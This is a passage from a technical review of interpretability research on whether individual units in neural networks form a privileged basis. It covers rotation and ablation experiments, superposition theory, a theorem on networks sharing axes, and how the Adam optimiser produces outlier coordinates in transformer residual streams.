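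De Varda and colleagues (November 2026) applied the full comparison of random, standard and optimal bases to 12 language models from six families. The largest model has 3 billion parameters, and three of the models are from the Mamba family, which does not use the transformer architecture. The units are the coordinates of the residual stream, which has no activation function acting on each coordinate.

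The researchers ran 627 sentences through every model and averaged each unit's activation over the words of each sentence. They left out the first token (a word or piece of a word) because its activations in most models were so large that they inflated the match. They used 60% of the sentences to find the best partner for each unit, 20% to choose the best rotation, and the remaining 20% to measure the correlation. They compared every other model with Pythia-160M, a small research model.

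They also compared the models with brain scans from two experiments in an earlier study, in which people read the same sentences. They selected the voxels that responded most selectively and reliably to language.

| Target | Correlation in the standard basis | After a random rotation | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 | 8% |
| Brain, first experiment | 0.065 | 0.054 | 17% |
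| Brain, second experiment | 0.071 | 0.052 | 27% |

The differences are small but consistent. The match between models declined in all 12 pairs, by an average of 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). In both brain experiments, all 12 models matched better in the standard basis. The brain correlations are low partly because the scans are noisy. This noise should reduce the match in both bases by about the same proportion, so the relative fall is more informative than the absolute one.

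Random mixtures also reach a correlation of 0.25, so most of the correlation between models has little to do with the axes. Sharing an architecture made one pair of models more similar without making their axes noticeably more special. These were two copies of Pythia-160M with different random starting points. Their correlation in the standard basis was 0.30, the highest of any pair, but rotation lowered it about as much as it did for pairs from different families.

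De Varda and colleagues started from the standard axes and adjusted a rotation by gradient descent until the match stopped improving on held-out sentences. The rotated basis matched better than the standard basis for every model and every target, by a large margin when the target was another model and a smaller one when it was brain data. They scored it on new sentences, so overfitting cannot explain the gain. The search could also have missed an even better rotation, so the true gap may be larger.

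A large gain from rotation means much of the information a single unit carries in one model is also present in the other, but spread over many units. De Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical", meaning they are less arbitrary than random directions but far from the best available.

The study also compares trained networks with untrained ones, a comparison that is missing for ResNet20. De Varda and colleagues measured the advantage of the standard basis at 29 points during training in pairs of Pythia models of five sizes. The models in each pair differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. Before training, the average advantage was 0.003, which was not significantly different from zero. By the end it had grown to 0.014, with the largest increase in the later part of training. Training therefore produces most of the agreement on axes in these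 models. This makes it plausible that the same is true of vision networks, but a ReLU layer may have more of an advantage before training than the residual stream does.

They next replaced the second model with linguistic features that people can name, such as whether an invented word has the right ending, whether a sentence is grammatical, and how strongly people associate a word with each of six senses. For each feature, they found the unit that correlated with it best. After a random rotation, the best correlation fell by between 0.018 for grammar and 0.054 for the senses, and for each type of feature it fell in at least 9 of the 12 models. This extends the network dissection result to language, since the units matched human concepts better than random directions did. But the best rotation again did far better than the original units, and a single rotation fitted to all the features worked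 about as well as a separate one for each.

In a further test, De Varda and colleagues examined how many units are needed to read off a feature. They fitted a weighted sum of all the units to predict each feature. In every model, a few units carried more of the total weight in the standard basis than after a random rotation. The axes thus affect how concentrated the information is, even when no single unit represents a feature.

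De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may require more reuse of the same units than vision does, because a model has to represent grammar, word meaning and context in one set of activations. But the contrast with vision networks may also depend on where researchers measure the activations. Vision studies often use layers with a ReLU, whereas the residual stream of a language model has no activation function. *Contravariance Theory* derives shared axes from the constraints of a hard task, but only for layers whose activation function acts on each unit separately, so its prediction does not cover the residual stream. Language models also have such layers inside each block, and applying the same test to their units would show whether the weaker effect comes from language itself or from where the activations were measured.

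## Experiments that rotate, remove or retrain units

A match between a unit and a concept, or between units of two networks, is a correlation, and the network might classify images just as well without that match. Researchers can rotate a layer's axes or remove units to test whether performance depends on them. They can also change a network's design or training to learn what the axes themselves depend on.

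### Rotation before the activation function

Brown and colleagues started with a Myrtle-CNN, a small convolutional network, trained to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the first layer's pre-activations, the weighted sums that enter the activation function, by a random orthogonal matrix. They then froze that layer and retrained all the layers above it on the same images. They repeated this procedure for the second layer and so on up the network. Each frozen layer computed σ(OA(x)) instead of σ(A(x)), where A(x) is the layer's pre-activations, σ is the activation function and O is the rotation.

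Even after retraining, the rotations raised the error about as much as giving the same layers random, untrained weights, and the error rose further as the rotations reached deeper layers. When Brown and colleagues rotated and froze only one layer at a time, the error also increased significantly, again more in deeper layers. Rotating the first few layers raised the error relatively little, which fits earlier evidence that random weights can replace a vision network's early layers with little loss of performance.

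A rotation after the activation function does little damage, as Zhou, Bau and colleagues found with AlexNet. A rotation before a ReLU does more because it changes which information the ReLU discards. Suppose two units measure fur and grass, and two photographs give them the values (1, 3) and (0, 4). The ReLU leaves both patterns unchanged, so later layers can tell the photographs apart. If we first rotate the patterns by 45 degrees, they become (−1.41, 2.83) and (−2.83, 2.83), and the ReLU turns both into (0, 2.83). Retraining later layers cannot recover the difference. The ReLU also discards information in the original axes, but training has adjusted the weights so that the network works without it.

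The rotated layers preserved every distance and angle between the trained pre-activations, yet they were about as useful as random layers. The learned geometry is evidently of little use unless it is aligned with the axes along which the activation function acts. Some of the damage may occur because the rotation mixes the units' biases along with the features. A unit's bias is a constant that determines how strongly a feature must be present before a ReLU gives a nonzero output. Retraining only the biases of the rotated layer would show how much of the damage they explain.

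This is good evidence that performance depends on the basis, but not that the trained basis is the best one or that people can interpret it. Other bases work too, since separately trained networks perform well even though their units only partly match.

### Moving the axes of the activation function

If the activation function makes the axes special, then changing the directions along which it acts should change where activations cluster. Bird tested this in small autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of activations and then reconstruct the image from that list. The ordinary tanh function squashes each unit's value into the range from −1 to 1. Bird's basic idea was to squash the activations along a chosen set of unit-length vectors b_i instead:

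σ(x) = Σ_i tanh(x · b_i) b_i

The formula gives ordinary tanh if these vectors are the units' own axes. With a different set of perpendicular vectors, the network has a privileged basis that does not align with its units' axes. Bird extended the formula to allow more or fewer directions than a basis has.

Other parts of a network can favour particular axes too, so Bird kept them as neutral as possible. Bird trained the networks by gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam, started from normally distributed weights and used no normalization layers. The networks reconstructed images instead of classifying them, because a classifier has one output unit for each class, which might favour the units' axes. In the main experiment, no activation function came before the compressed layer that Bird measured, so any clustering there had to arise through training and not from a function squashing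 the activations directly.

Bird measured the clustering with the Spotlight Resonance Method:

1. Choose two privileged directions, b_α and b_β, which define a plane.
2. Run a set of images through the network and scale each activation vector to length one, so that only its direction matters.
3. Point an imaginary spotlight along b_α and find the share of vectors that fall within a fixed angle of it.
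4. Turn the spotlight through a small angle within the plane and count again, until it has completed a full circle.
5. Repeat this for every pair of privileged directions and plot the share against the spotlight's angle.

If R(θ) is the rotation through angle θ and D is the set of scaled vectors, the share is

f(θ) = (number of vectors d in D with d · R(θ)b_α ≥ ε) / (number of vectors in D)

The threshold ε sets the width of the beam. At ε = 0.9, the spotlight catches vectors within about 26 degrees of its centre.

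Suppose a layer has two units and we show it 100 images. Forty images give vectors within 10 degrees of the first axis, 35 give vectors within 10 degrees of the second, and the other 25 give vectors spread evenly around the circle. The spotlight catches about 44% of the vectors when it points along the first axis and 39% along the second, but only about 4% halfway between them. The share it catches therefore rises and falls as it passes each axis. If the vectors were spread evenly, that share would stay constant.

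In an MNIST autoencoder with a 24-unit compressed layer, few activation vectors fell within the spotlight at any angle before training. After training, the share inside the spotlight peaked at the privileged directions. The peaks reached about 90% of the images in some planes, but the share stayed close to zero in many others, so the activations apparently clustered around only some of the privileged directions. Bird repeated the measurement in a smaller network with random directions and with the units' axes, and found a regular oscillation only with the privileged directions.

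Bird concludes that activations align with units in ordinary networks because these networks apply the activation function to each unit separately, and that the standard basis has little other significance. This is consistent with Godfrey and colleagues' finding in image classifiers that a ResNet-50 without ReLUs on its block outputs lost the usual advantage of units over rotated axes.

The activation function did not always make activations cluster along its own axes. When Bird used one more privileged direction than there were units, the activations clustered between those directions in small autoencoders but along them in larger ones. A privileged basis can therefore shape a layer's activations without aligning the layer's features with the axes.

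Clustering also doesn't show that a direction has a meaning. To look for meanings, Bird compared how images from different CIFAR-10 classes were distributed along hand-picked privileged directions. One direction separated ships and aeroplanes from frogs, horses and deer, which Bird interpreted as the presence or absence of sky and water. Another seemed to separate vehicles from pets, and a third seemed to respond to eyes. Some other directions showed no such differences between classes. Bird calls the results preliminary and the interpretations subjective.

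### Activation functions without special directions

Moving the privileged basis shows that alignment follows the activation function, but every network in that comparison had some privileged basis. In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, Bird removed it altogether by replacing ordinary tanh with its rotation-symmetric counterpart:

σ(x) = tanh(‖x‖) x/‖x‖

The rotation-symmetric version of tanh shortens a vector without changing its direction. For example, the vector (2, 0.5) lies 14 degrees from the first axis. Ordinary tanh turns it into (0.96, 0.46), about 26 degrees from that axis, while the rotation-symmetric version turns it into (0.94, 0.23), still at 14 degrees. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) calls a symmetry designed into a function in this way "prescribed".

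Bird trained autoencoders on CIFAR images and measured a layer of 18 units. To see the shape of the clusters, Bird selected activation vectors close to the plane of two units' axes, projected them onto it, and overlaid the results for all pairs of axes. Unlike the spotlight, this method keeps the vectors' lengths.

All five networks with ordinary tanh developed narrow beams, either along the axes or diagonally between them. The five with the rotation-symmetric version had smoother distributions with no particular alignment. By the end of training, a typical network with ordinary tanh had about 200,000 projected points close enough to the planes for Bird to plot, compared with about 2,000 in one with the symmetric version. The result was similar for Leaky-ReLU, a ReLU variant that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. Leaky-ReLU does not level off for large values as tanh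 does, so levelling off is unlikely to have caused the alignment.

In a deeper autoencoder, several of the rotation-symmetric networks still formed clusters despite having no privileged basis, but at angles largely unrelated to the units. Some plots also showed faint concentrations along the units' axes. Bird attributes these to the way the method overlays planes, because they persisted when the same networks were measured along rotated axes.

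Together, the two studies are strong evidence that an activation function can cause axis alignment in small autoencoders. They don't show how much of the alignment in a large image classifier comes from its activation functions, because Bird deliberately excluded other possible causes, such as the class labels and the optimiser. In preliminary results, stronger clustering was also associated with higher reconstruction error, so the alignment may not benefit the network.

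### Networks trained to match or avoid a reference

Researchers can also test whether axes affect performance by controlling the axes during training. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues trained 100 AlexNets and 80 Myrtle-CNNs to classify CIFAR-10 images. They combined the usual loss for wrong answers with a term that either rewarded or penalised a high soft matching score between one layer and the same layer of a reference network. Each network trained for 20 passes through the images.

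For every layer, the networks trained to match the reference were significantly more accurate than those trained to avoid it (p < 0.0001). The accuracy gap was larger in deeper layers, where Brown and colleagues' rotations had also done more damage. Srivastava and colleagues take this as support for the hypothesis that privileged axes help a network whose activation functions break rotational symmetry.

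Another possible explanation is that the two groups of networks represent different information, which can lower the soft matching score just as rotating the axes can. If the reference is a good classifier, a network that avoids it may have to give up useful features, while one that matches it may benefit from having it as a teacher. To isolate the effect of the axes, one could vary the soft matching score while holding a rotation-invariant score, such as CKA, constant. The published abstract also doesn't compare either group with networks trained in the ordinary way, so one can't tell from it whether matching the reference helped or avoiding it hurt.

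### Removing single units

The simplest intervention on a trained network is ablation, which usually means setting a unit's activation to zero for every image. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used it to test whether units that respond mainly to one class are especially important. They measured this preference with a class selectivity index:

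selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for its preferred class, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else scores 0.5, and one that responds only to dogs scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage removing it would do. The correlation between the two was 0.095 in a network trained on MNIST. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, mainly because of the early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective units were no more important than unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods focused on highly selective units, including optimising images to activate single units, may be misleading.

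"On the importance of single directions for generalization" tested random directions by adding random noise to all the units at once. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels were more sensitive to this noise than networks trained on correct labels. The paper did not compare removing a unit with removing a random direction, so its results can rank units against each other but cannot show whether units matter more than other directions.

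Removing a unit can also greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points.

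For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 percentage points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

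Zhou and colleagues also found that removing units with high class selectivity reduced overall accuracy less than removing other units, but it reduced accuracy more for the class most affected. This could explain the earlier result of Morcos and colleagues. A specialised unit matters to only a few classes, so removing it has little effect on accuracy averaged over hundreds of them.

### Removing random directions

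Zhou and colleagues then made the comparison that the earlier study lacked. They rotated a layer randomly, set one coordinate to zero and reversed the rotation. For an activation pattern h and a direction v, this gives

h − (h · v)v

For example, removing the direction (0.71, 0.71) from the activation pattern (3, 1) leaves (1, −1). Removing a unit's own axis sets that unit's activation to zero.

Random directions are a necessary baseline because removing any direction will probably cause a noticeable drop in accuracy for at least one of the 1,000 classes. The ImageNet validation set that Zhou and colleagues used has 50 images per class, so one changed prediction moves a class's accuracy by two points.

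In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and a late layer of ResNet-18, removing a unit hurt its worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did. Removing a unit also had a larger effect on overall accuracy, but the gap was so small that the graphs magnify it a thousandfold. The clear difference is that information about particular classes is more concentrated along single units than along random directions.

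Averaged over all axes, removing a unit takes away the same amount of squared activation as removing a rotated direction. This is because, for any image, the squared projections onto any full set of perpendicular axes add up to the squared length of the activation vector. So a larger loss of activity does not by itself explain why units have this effect.

This is the best direct evidence from ablation that the standard basis is special, although random directions are again a weak comparison. Removing a direction fitted to bedroom photographs might reduce accuracy on the bedroom class more than removing any single unit, but Zhou and colleagues did not test such directions.

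They also tested how training affects specialisation by applying channel dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which switches off a random half of the layer's units in each training step. Removing any single unit then did much less damage to the worst-affected class, and network dissection found far fewer interpretable units. Overall accuracy was two points lower. Single units one layer earlier became more important, apparently in compensation. Dropout acts on each unit separately, so it treats the unit axes differently from other directions. Yet it discourages the network from concentrating information on those axes, because any unit may be missing at a given step.

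### Removing groups of units

In 2020, Bau and colleagues ablated units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes. For each class, they measured how accurately the network could distinguish it from all the others, where guessing gives 50%. They ranked the layer's 512 units on training images, then used held-out images to measure the effect of removing them, so that a lucky choice of units would not inflate the result.

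The four most important units for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern was similar for other classes. On average, removing a class's top 20 units lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Units that were important to many classes also tended to match a concept more closely than units important to one class or none, which links the labels from network dissection to the network's performance.

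Bau and colleagues also studied a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3%, and the generator filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door units could add a door to a building, but almost never to a tree or the sky. The units therefore help cause the objects they match to appear, although later layers determine whether the object fits its surroundings.

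These experiments show that a small group of units is responsible for much of a class's accuracy, but they did not include random directions, and a small group of other directions might matter as much. A rough calculation suggests that random directions would do worse. Suppose a class depended on a single direction in a layer of 512 units. Of 512 random axes, the 20 closest to that direction would capture about 23% of its squared length. Twenty units could capture all of it if the direction involved only those units. But a learned set of 20 directions might do as well as the units or better.

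### Training for or against class selectivity

Ablation shows what a finished network relies on, not what it needed to learn. It can also underestimate a property's importance if several units provide the same information, since removing one leaves the others in place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided both problems by changing selectivity during training. They trained networks to minimise

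loss = classification loss − α × average class selectivity

Training discourages selective units when α is negative and encourages them when it is positive. The average covers every convolutional layer but not the output layer, which has to be selective. Twenty networks were trained for each setting.

| Network | Images | Reduction in average selectivity | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
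| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | about 2.5-fold | no change |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | about 20-fold | about 2 points lower |
| VGG16-like network | CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG16-like network | CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | about 1 point lower |

Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest setting they tried. At α = 5, the ResNet-18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

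These results are consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that removing a bed unit made their network worse at recognising bedrooms. That network had learned to use the unit, but another network can learn to recognise bedrooms by spreading the information over many units.

A network could also satisfy the penalty on unit selectivity by rotating its selective directions away from the units, which would leave it as selective as before, but along other axes. In the first of two checks for this, Leavitt and Morcos compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores rotations. If the penalty had only rotated the activations, networks trained with it should have been as similar to ordinary networks as to each other. In nearly every setting, they were significantly less similar to ordinary networks.

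Leavitt and Morcos then searched for the weighted sums of units with the highest class selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty on selectivity grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it stayed about the same. The penalty therefore reduced selectivity in most layers, rather than just moving it from single units into combinations of units. The best weighted sums were always more selective than single units, even in networks trained without the penalty, which they expected because the search picks the most selective combinations.

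Neither check included random directions, so the study does not show whether units are more class-selective than chance. It does show that these networks can classify images well with little class selectivity in individual units. A unit with low class selectivity may still detect a single visual concept. For example, a snow unit may respond to ski resorts, glaciers and snowfields alike.

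## Theories of why features would align with units

Bird and Godfrey's group traced the special status of the axes to the activation function, but their experiments don't explain why training would place features along them. One explanation starts from interference, the error that one feature's presence causes in the network's estimate of another.

### Interference and the unit axes

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial features, each of which is either absent or has a random strength between 0 and 1. The simplest network compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx and then reconstructs it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Column W_i of the matrix is the direction of feature i, and I_i is the feature's importance, which sets how heavily errors on it count. Without the final ReLU, the loss is roughly

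L ≈ Σ_i I_i(1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j(W_i · W_j)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second measures interference, which is zero when all the directions are perpendicular. Rotating every direction together changes neither sum, so avoiding interference does not by itself favour the unit axes.

The axes matter once the hidden layer has its own ReLU. Suppose one unit represents fur and another grass, and photographs of lawns produce a false fur signal of 0.2. A bias of −0.2 on the fur unit removes the error, turning (0.2, 1) into (0, 1). Real fur of strength 1 drops to 0.8, but a larger weight in the next layer can restore it.

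If we rotate the features by 45 degrees, fur lies along (0.71, 0.71) and grass along (−0.71, 0.71). Both units now carry both features, so a bias on either unit affects fur and grass together. As with any rotation before a ReLU, the layer may also give two different photographs the same output.

Klindt and colleagues gave a more formal version of this argument in the appendix to their 2023 paper. The signs of K pre-activations divide the space into 2^K regions. With three units, the ReLU leaves one of the eight regions unchanged, flattens three onto planes and three onto single axes, and reduces the last to zero. When only one unit is positive, that unit carries everything the layer passes on about the image. Klindt and colleagues therefore predicted that units that are often active while others are inactive would be easier to interpret.

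They tested this in the early ResNet-50 layer from their other experiments. Units whose activity rose and fell with the average of the other units had significantly lower interpretability scores, as predicted. This is only indirect support, because a unit that follows the average may be responding to something general such as contrast. Regions with a single active unit are also extremely rare in a wide layer. If each of 256 units were independently positive half the time, the chance of exactly one being positive would be 256/2^256, or effectively zero, so the argument holds only if activations are much sparser than that.

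A more direct prediction is that moving or removing the activation function's axes will change the alignment. This happened in Bird's autoencoders and in Godfrey and colleagues' modified ResNet-50.

### When sharing a dimension pays

The argument so far assumes there are enough units for all the features. If there are too few, the network must either drop some features or accept interference. Elhage and colleagues studied the smallest case, in which two features share one hidden dimension.

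For simplicity, suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and there are no biases. The network can either represent the first feature alone, with W = (1, 0), or represent both features with opposite signs, with W = (1, −1).

| Features present | Output with W = (1, 0) | Output with W = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0), correct | (1, 0), correct |
| Second only | (0, 0), wrong | (0, 1), correct |
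| Both | (1, 0), wrong | (0, 0), wrong |

With opposite signs, the first feature gives h = 1. The reconstruction before the ReLU is (1, −1), and the ReLU removes the −1. The scheme fails only when both features are present, because they cancel.

Let p be the probability that each feature is present, independently of the other, and let the second feature have importance I compared with 1 for the first. The expected loss is pI for the dedicated dimension and p²(1 + I) for the shared one. Sharing is therefore better when

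p < I/(1 + I)

If the features are equally important and each is present in 5% of images, sharing reduces the loss from 0.05 to 0.005. If each is present in 80% of images, sharing raises the loss from 0.8 to 1.28. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, sharing reduces the loss only when p is below about 9%. Without the final ReLU, the loss from sharing would be p(1 + I), which is always greater than pI, the loss without sharing.

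Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent two features in one dimension, with ten networks at each of many combinations of feature sparsity and importance. As these varied, the best solution switched abruptly between ignoring the second feature, sharing the dimension between both features (superposition), and dedicating it to the second feature. Superposition requires more features than dimensions, features that rarely occur together, and a nonlinearity that can filter out some of the interference.

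### Polysemantic units in a privileged basis

A ReLU on the hidden dimension in this example would turn −1 into 0 and erase the second feature, so a layer with ReLUs needs a different way to share its units. Elhage and colleagues studied networks with ten features of decreasing importance and five ReLU units. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss.

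| How often each feature is present | Units with one feature | Units that share features |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% of inputs | 5 | None |
| About 20–50% | 3 | 2 units for 3 features |
| About 15% | 2 | 3 units for 5 features |
| About 12% | 1 | 4 units for 6 features |
| About 5–8% | None | 5 units for 8 features |
| At most 4% | None | A different pair of units for each feature |

Five units form ten pairs, so each of the ten features in the last row can have its own pair. Every unit is then polysemantic, but the axes are still special because each feature uses two particular units instead of a random mixture of all five. A privileged basis and superposition can therefore coexist, and a layer can contain both units with one meaning and units with several, as researchers have found in vision networks.

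These networks gain nothing from the hidden ReLU, because they only have to copy their input. When Elhage and colleagues gave the hidden units biases, the networks learned positive biases that kept the activations above zero, so the ReLU had no effect. The researchers therefore also trained networks to compute absolute values, which requires a nonlinearity. Computing the absolute value of one feature takes two units, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

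With 100 features and 40 units, each unit represented one feature when features were common. A few units became slightly polysemantic when each feature was present in 10% of inputs, and all were highly polysemantic at 0.1%. At frequencies between these, many units had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. The inputs that activated such a unit most strongly would nearly all contain its main feature, while weaker activations would have more varied causes. The ResNet-50 unit that Oikarinen and Weng found to respond strongly to snow and more weakly to dog-like animals fits this pattern, although superposition is not the only possible explanation.

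The theory predicts that features will share units less when more units are available. Zimmermann and colleagues' results give this only mixed support, because they found units easier to interpret in wider layers but not in larger networks. A larger network may also represent more features, which would cancel the benefit of its extra units, so the prediction is hard to test without an independent count of features.

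### A theorem about networks that solve the same task

Superposition and interference concern how one network arranges its features. In *Contravariance Theory*, Dan Yamins and Aran Nayebi ask when two networks must have the same axes. Their main theorems cover layers in which each unit applies a ReLU, or a smooth version called softplus, to a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant.

Two layers match weakly if an affine map converts one network's pre-activations into the other's for every input in the task. They match strongly if each unit has its own counterpart in the other network that differs only in scale. A layer and a rotated copy of its pre-activations match weakly but not strongly.

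The first theorem states that if two networks match weakly at two adjacent layers, every unit the first network uses in the earlier layer has a counterpart in the second network. A ReLU unit counts as used if some inputs make its pre-activation positive, others make it negative, and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight.

The proof relies on the bend in the ReLU's graph. A fur unit's output stays flat until its pre-activation passes zero and then rises, so the next layer's response bends at that point. An affine map can stretch or combine responses, but it can't remove the bend or move it to different photographs. If the second network's units measured fur plus grass and grass minus fur, its responses would bend for different photographs. The next layers then couldn't match even weakly, which contradicts the assumption.

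The difficulty of the task determines how many units this covers. Let m be the smallest number of used units with which any network of the given architecture can reach a certain loss, and let d be the layer's width. The theorem guarantees that at least a fraction m/d of the axes match. For a 256-unit layer, the guaranteed fraction is about 78% if m is 200 and about 8% if m is 20.

A second theorem assumes a weak match only at the last layer, instead of at every layer. If the networks are minimal, meaning roughly that no layer contains redundant units, this implies a strong match in the earlier layers. The exceptions occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that hard tasks cause privileged axes, and that separately trained networks with minimal solutions to such tasks will probably converge on the same axes.

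### How well the assumptions fit vision networks

Real networks only approximately meet the first assumption, a weak match. Yamins and Nayebi cite comparisons of AlexNet-like networks trained on ImageNet from different starting weights. Linear maps between the networks fit well before each activation function and much worse after it, then fit well again after the next layer's weighted sums. They interpret this repeated drop in fit as a sign that the networks use their nonlinearities.

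The separation is also a reason to doubt that the axes match closely. If every unit had a counterpart that differed only by a positive factor, the two would still match after the ReLU. The theorem also allows negative factors, so some units and their counterparts could be active for opposite sets of photographs. That could explain the poorer fit, but the fit could equally be poorer because many units have no close counterpart.

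There is a theoretical reason to expect weak matches. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network trained to classify recovers the variables behind its inputs up to a linear map. The representations of two such networks should then be linearly related. However, the result assumes that training reaches the best possible solution and that the task depends on all the variables. If the layers have fewer dimensions than there are variables, two networks could also lose different information when they compress the variables, and then no affine map could relate their representations exactly.

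It is harder to judge whether vision networks are minimal. Yamins and Nayebi argue that a network can have far more weights than it needs and still use most units in a given layer. They point out that ResNet's layers are fairly narrow compared with the variety of images in ImageNet, and they suggest measuring m by narrowing layers and retraining. Ablating any single unit in the last convolutional layer of Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet barely changed overall accuracy, which suggests some redundancy.

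Common image tasks may also be easy enough that networks can solve them in more than one way. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks to have less class-selective units. The representations in these networks differed from those in ordinary networks by more than a rotation, yet accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was similar.

Yamins and Nayebi also prove versions of their theorems for approximate matches, but errors can grow from layer to layer. If the error doubled at each of five layers, the squared error in the bound would grow by a factor of 1,024. They have not calculated the constants for standard architectures, so it is unclear whether the bound guarantees anything for a real AlexNet. They also note that training does not sample weights uniformly, so it might favour the exceptions that have zero volume.

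The theory correctly predicts that units in separately trained vision networks match better than rotated axes do. It also implies a near-complete match between units in ideal networks, but Brown and colleagues found that the units of separate ResNet20 networks were far from identical. This does not refute the theorems, since ResNet20 may not meet their assumptions. A better test would make the task harder while keeping the architecture fixed, then check whether the advantage of the standard basis increases.

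### The residual stream and the Adam optimiser

The theorems do not predict shared axes for a transformer's residual stream, because one could rotate the stream without changing the output by adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it. A feature should therefore spread over many coordinates. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a random direction of length one has a typical component of only 1/√1,280, or about 0.03, along each.

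In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of a language model sometimes took extreme values. They measured the effect with kurtosis, which for coordinates x_i with mean μ is

average of (x_i − μ)⁴ / [average of (x_i − μ)²]²

Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few values are extreme. For example, 999 normally distributed values with a variance of 1 and one value of 20 have a kurtosis of about 83. If features lie in random directions, the kurtosis across coordinates should be close to 3. Elhage and colleagues found much higher values in the standard basis and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

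The researchers first suspected the normalization layers, which treat coordinates slightly differently from other directions. The extreme values persisted when they replaced these layers with a version that does not depend on the choice of axes. They also considered rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, but rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its loss.

Elhage and colleagues then trained a model with a fixed rotation between the stream and the layers' computations. The stream's kurtosis fell to about 3, but the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates the layers computed in. When each layer had a different rotation, the extreme values almost disappeared there too. The layers apparently produce the effect together when they share a basis. This left the Adam optimizer as the main suspected cause.

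Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. Suppose two weights have a gradient of (3, 0.1). Gradient descent moves almost entirely along the first axis, while Adam's first step changes both weights equally, along (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes about (2.05, 2.19), and Adam again steps along (1, 1). Rotating that step back to the original coordinates gives (1.41, 0), a different direction from Adam's step without the rotation. Gradient descent would take the same step in either basis.

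If Adam causes the extreme values, they should disappear when the model is trained with gradient descent instead. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter language model with Adam and with gradient descent with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with gradient descent, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

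In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found a similar difference in a larger model, with a kurtosis of 140 under Adam and about 3 under gradient descent. But their gradient-descent model was also worse at predicting text, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the choice of axes. They therefore designed OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before applying Adam's rule. It removed the extreme values without reducing performance, which is strong evidence that these values depend on the axes along which Adam scales its updates.

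Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, also found that two transformers that differ only by a rotation diverge under Adam, starting at the first training step. By Singh's mathematical test, the newer optimiser Muon respects rotations, as gradient descent does. Checking whether models trained with Muon lack the extreme values would further test the explanation.

Extreme values do not necessarily represent anything, however. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the optimiser produces these coordinates as a by-product, because the same ones stand out whatever the input. But Caples and Neuhaus report early evidence that directions found by sparse autoencoders align with these coordinates. Neither group measured whether separately trained models share axes, so their results do not directly explain the small preference for the standard basis that de Varda and colleagues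 found across language models.

De Varda and colleagues suggest how Adam might contribute to that preference. Adam separately scales the update to each weight that connects a unit inside a block to the stream. If a coordinate receives most of its input from a few of those units, it may acquire their preferences, and the units may be similar in different models because they have activation functions. One could test this by checking whether the coordinates that match best across models receive their input from units that also match well.

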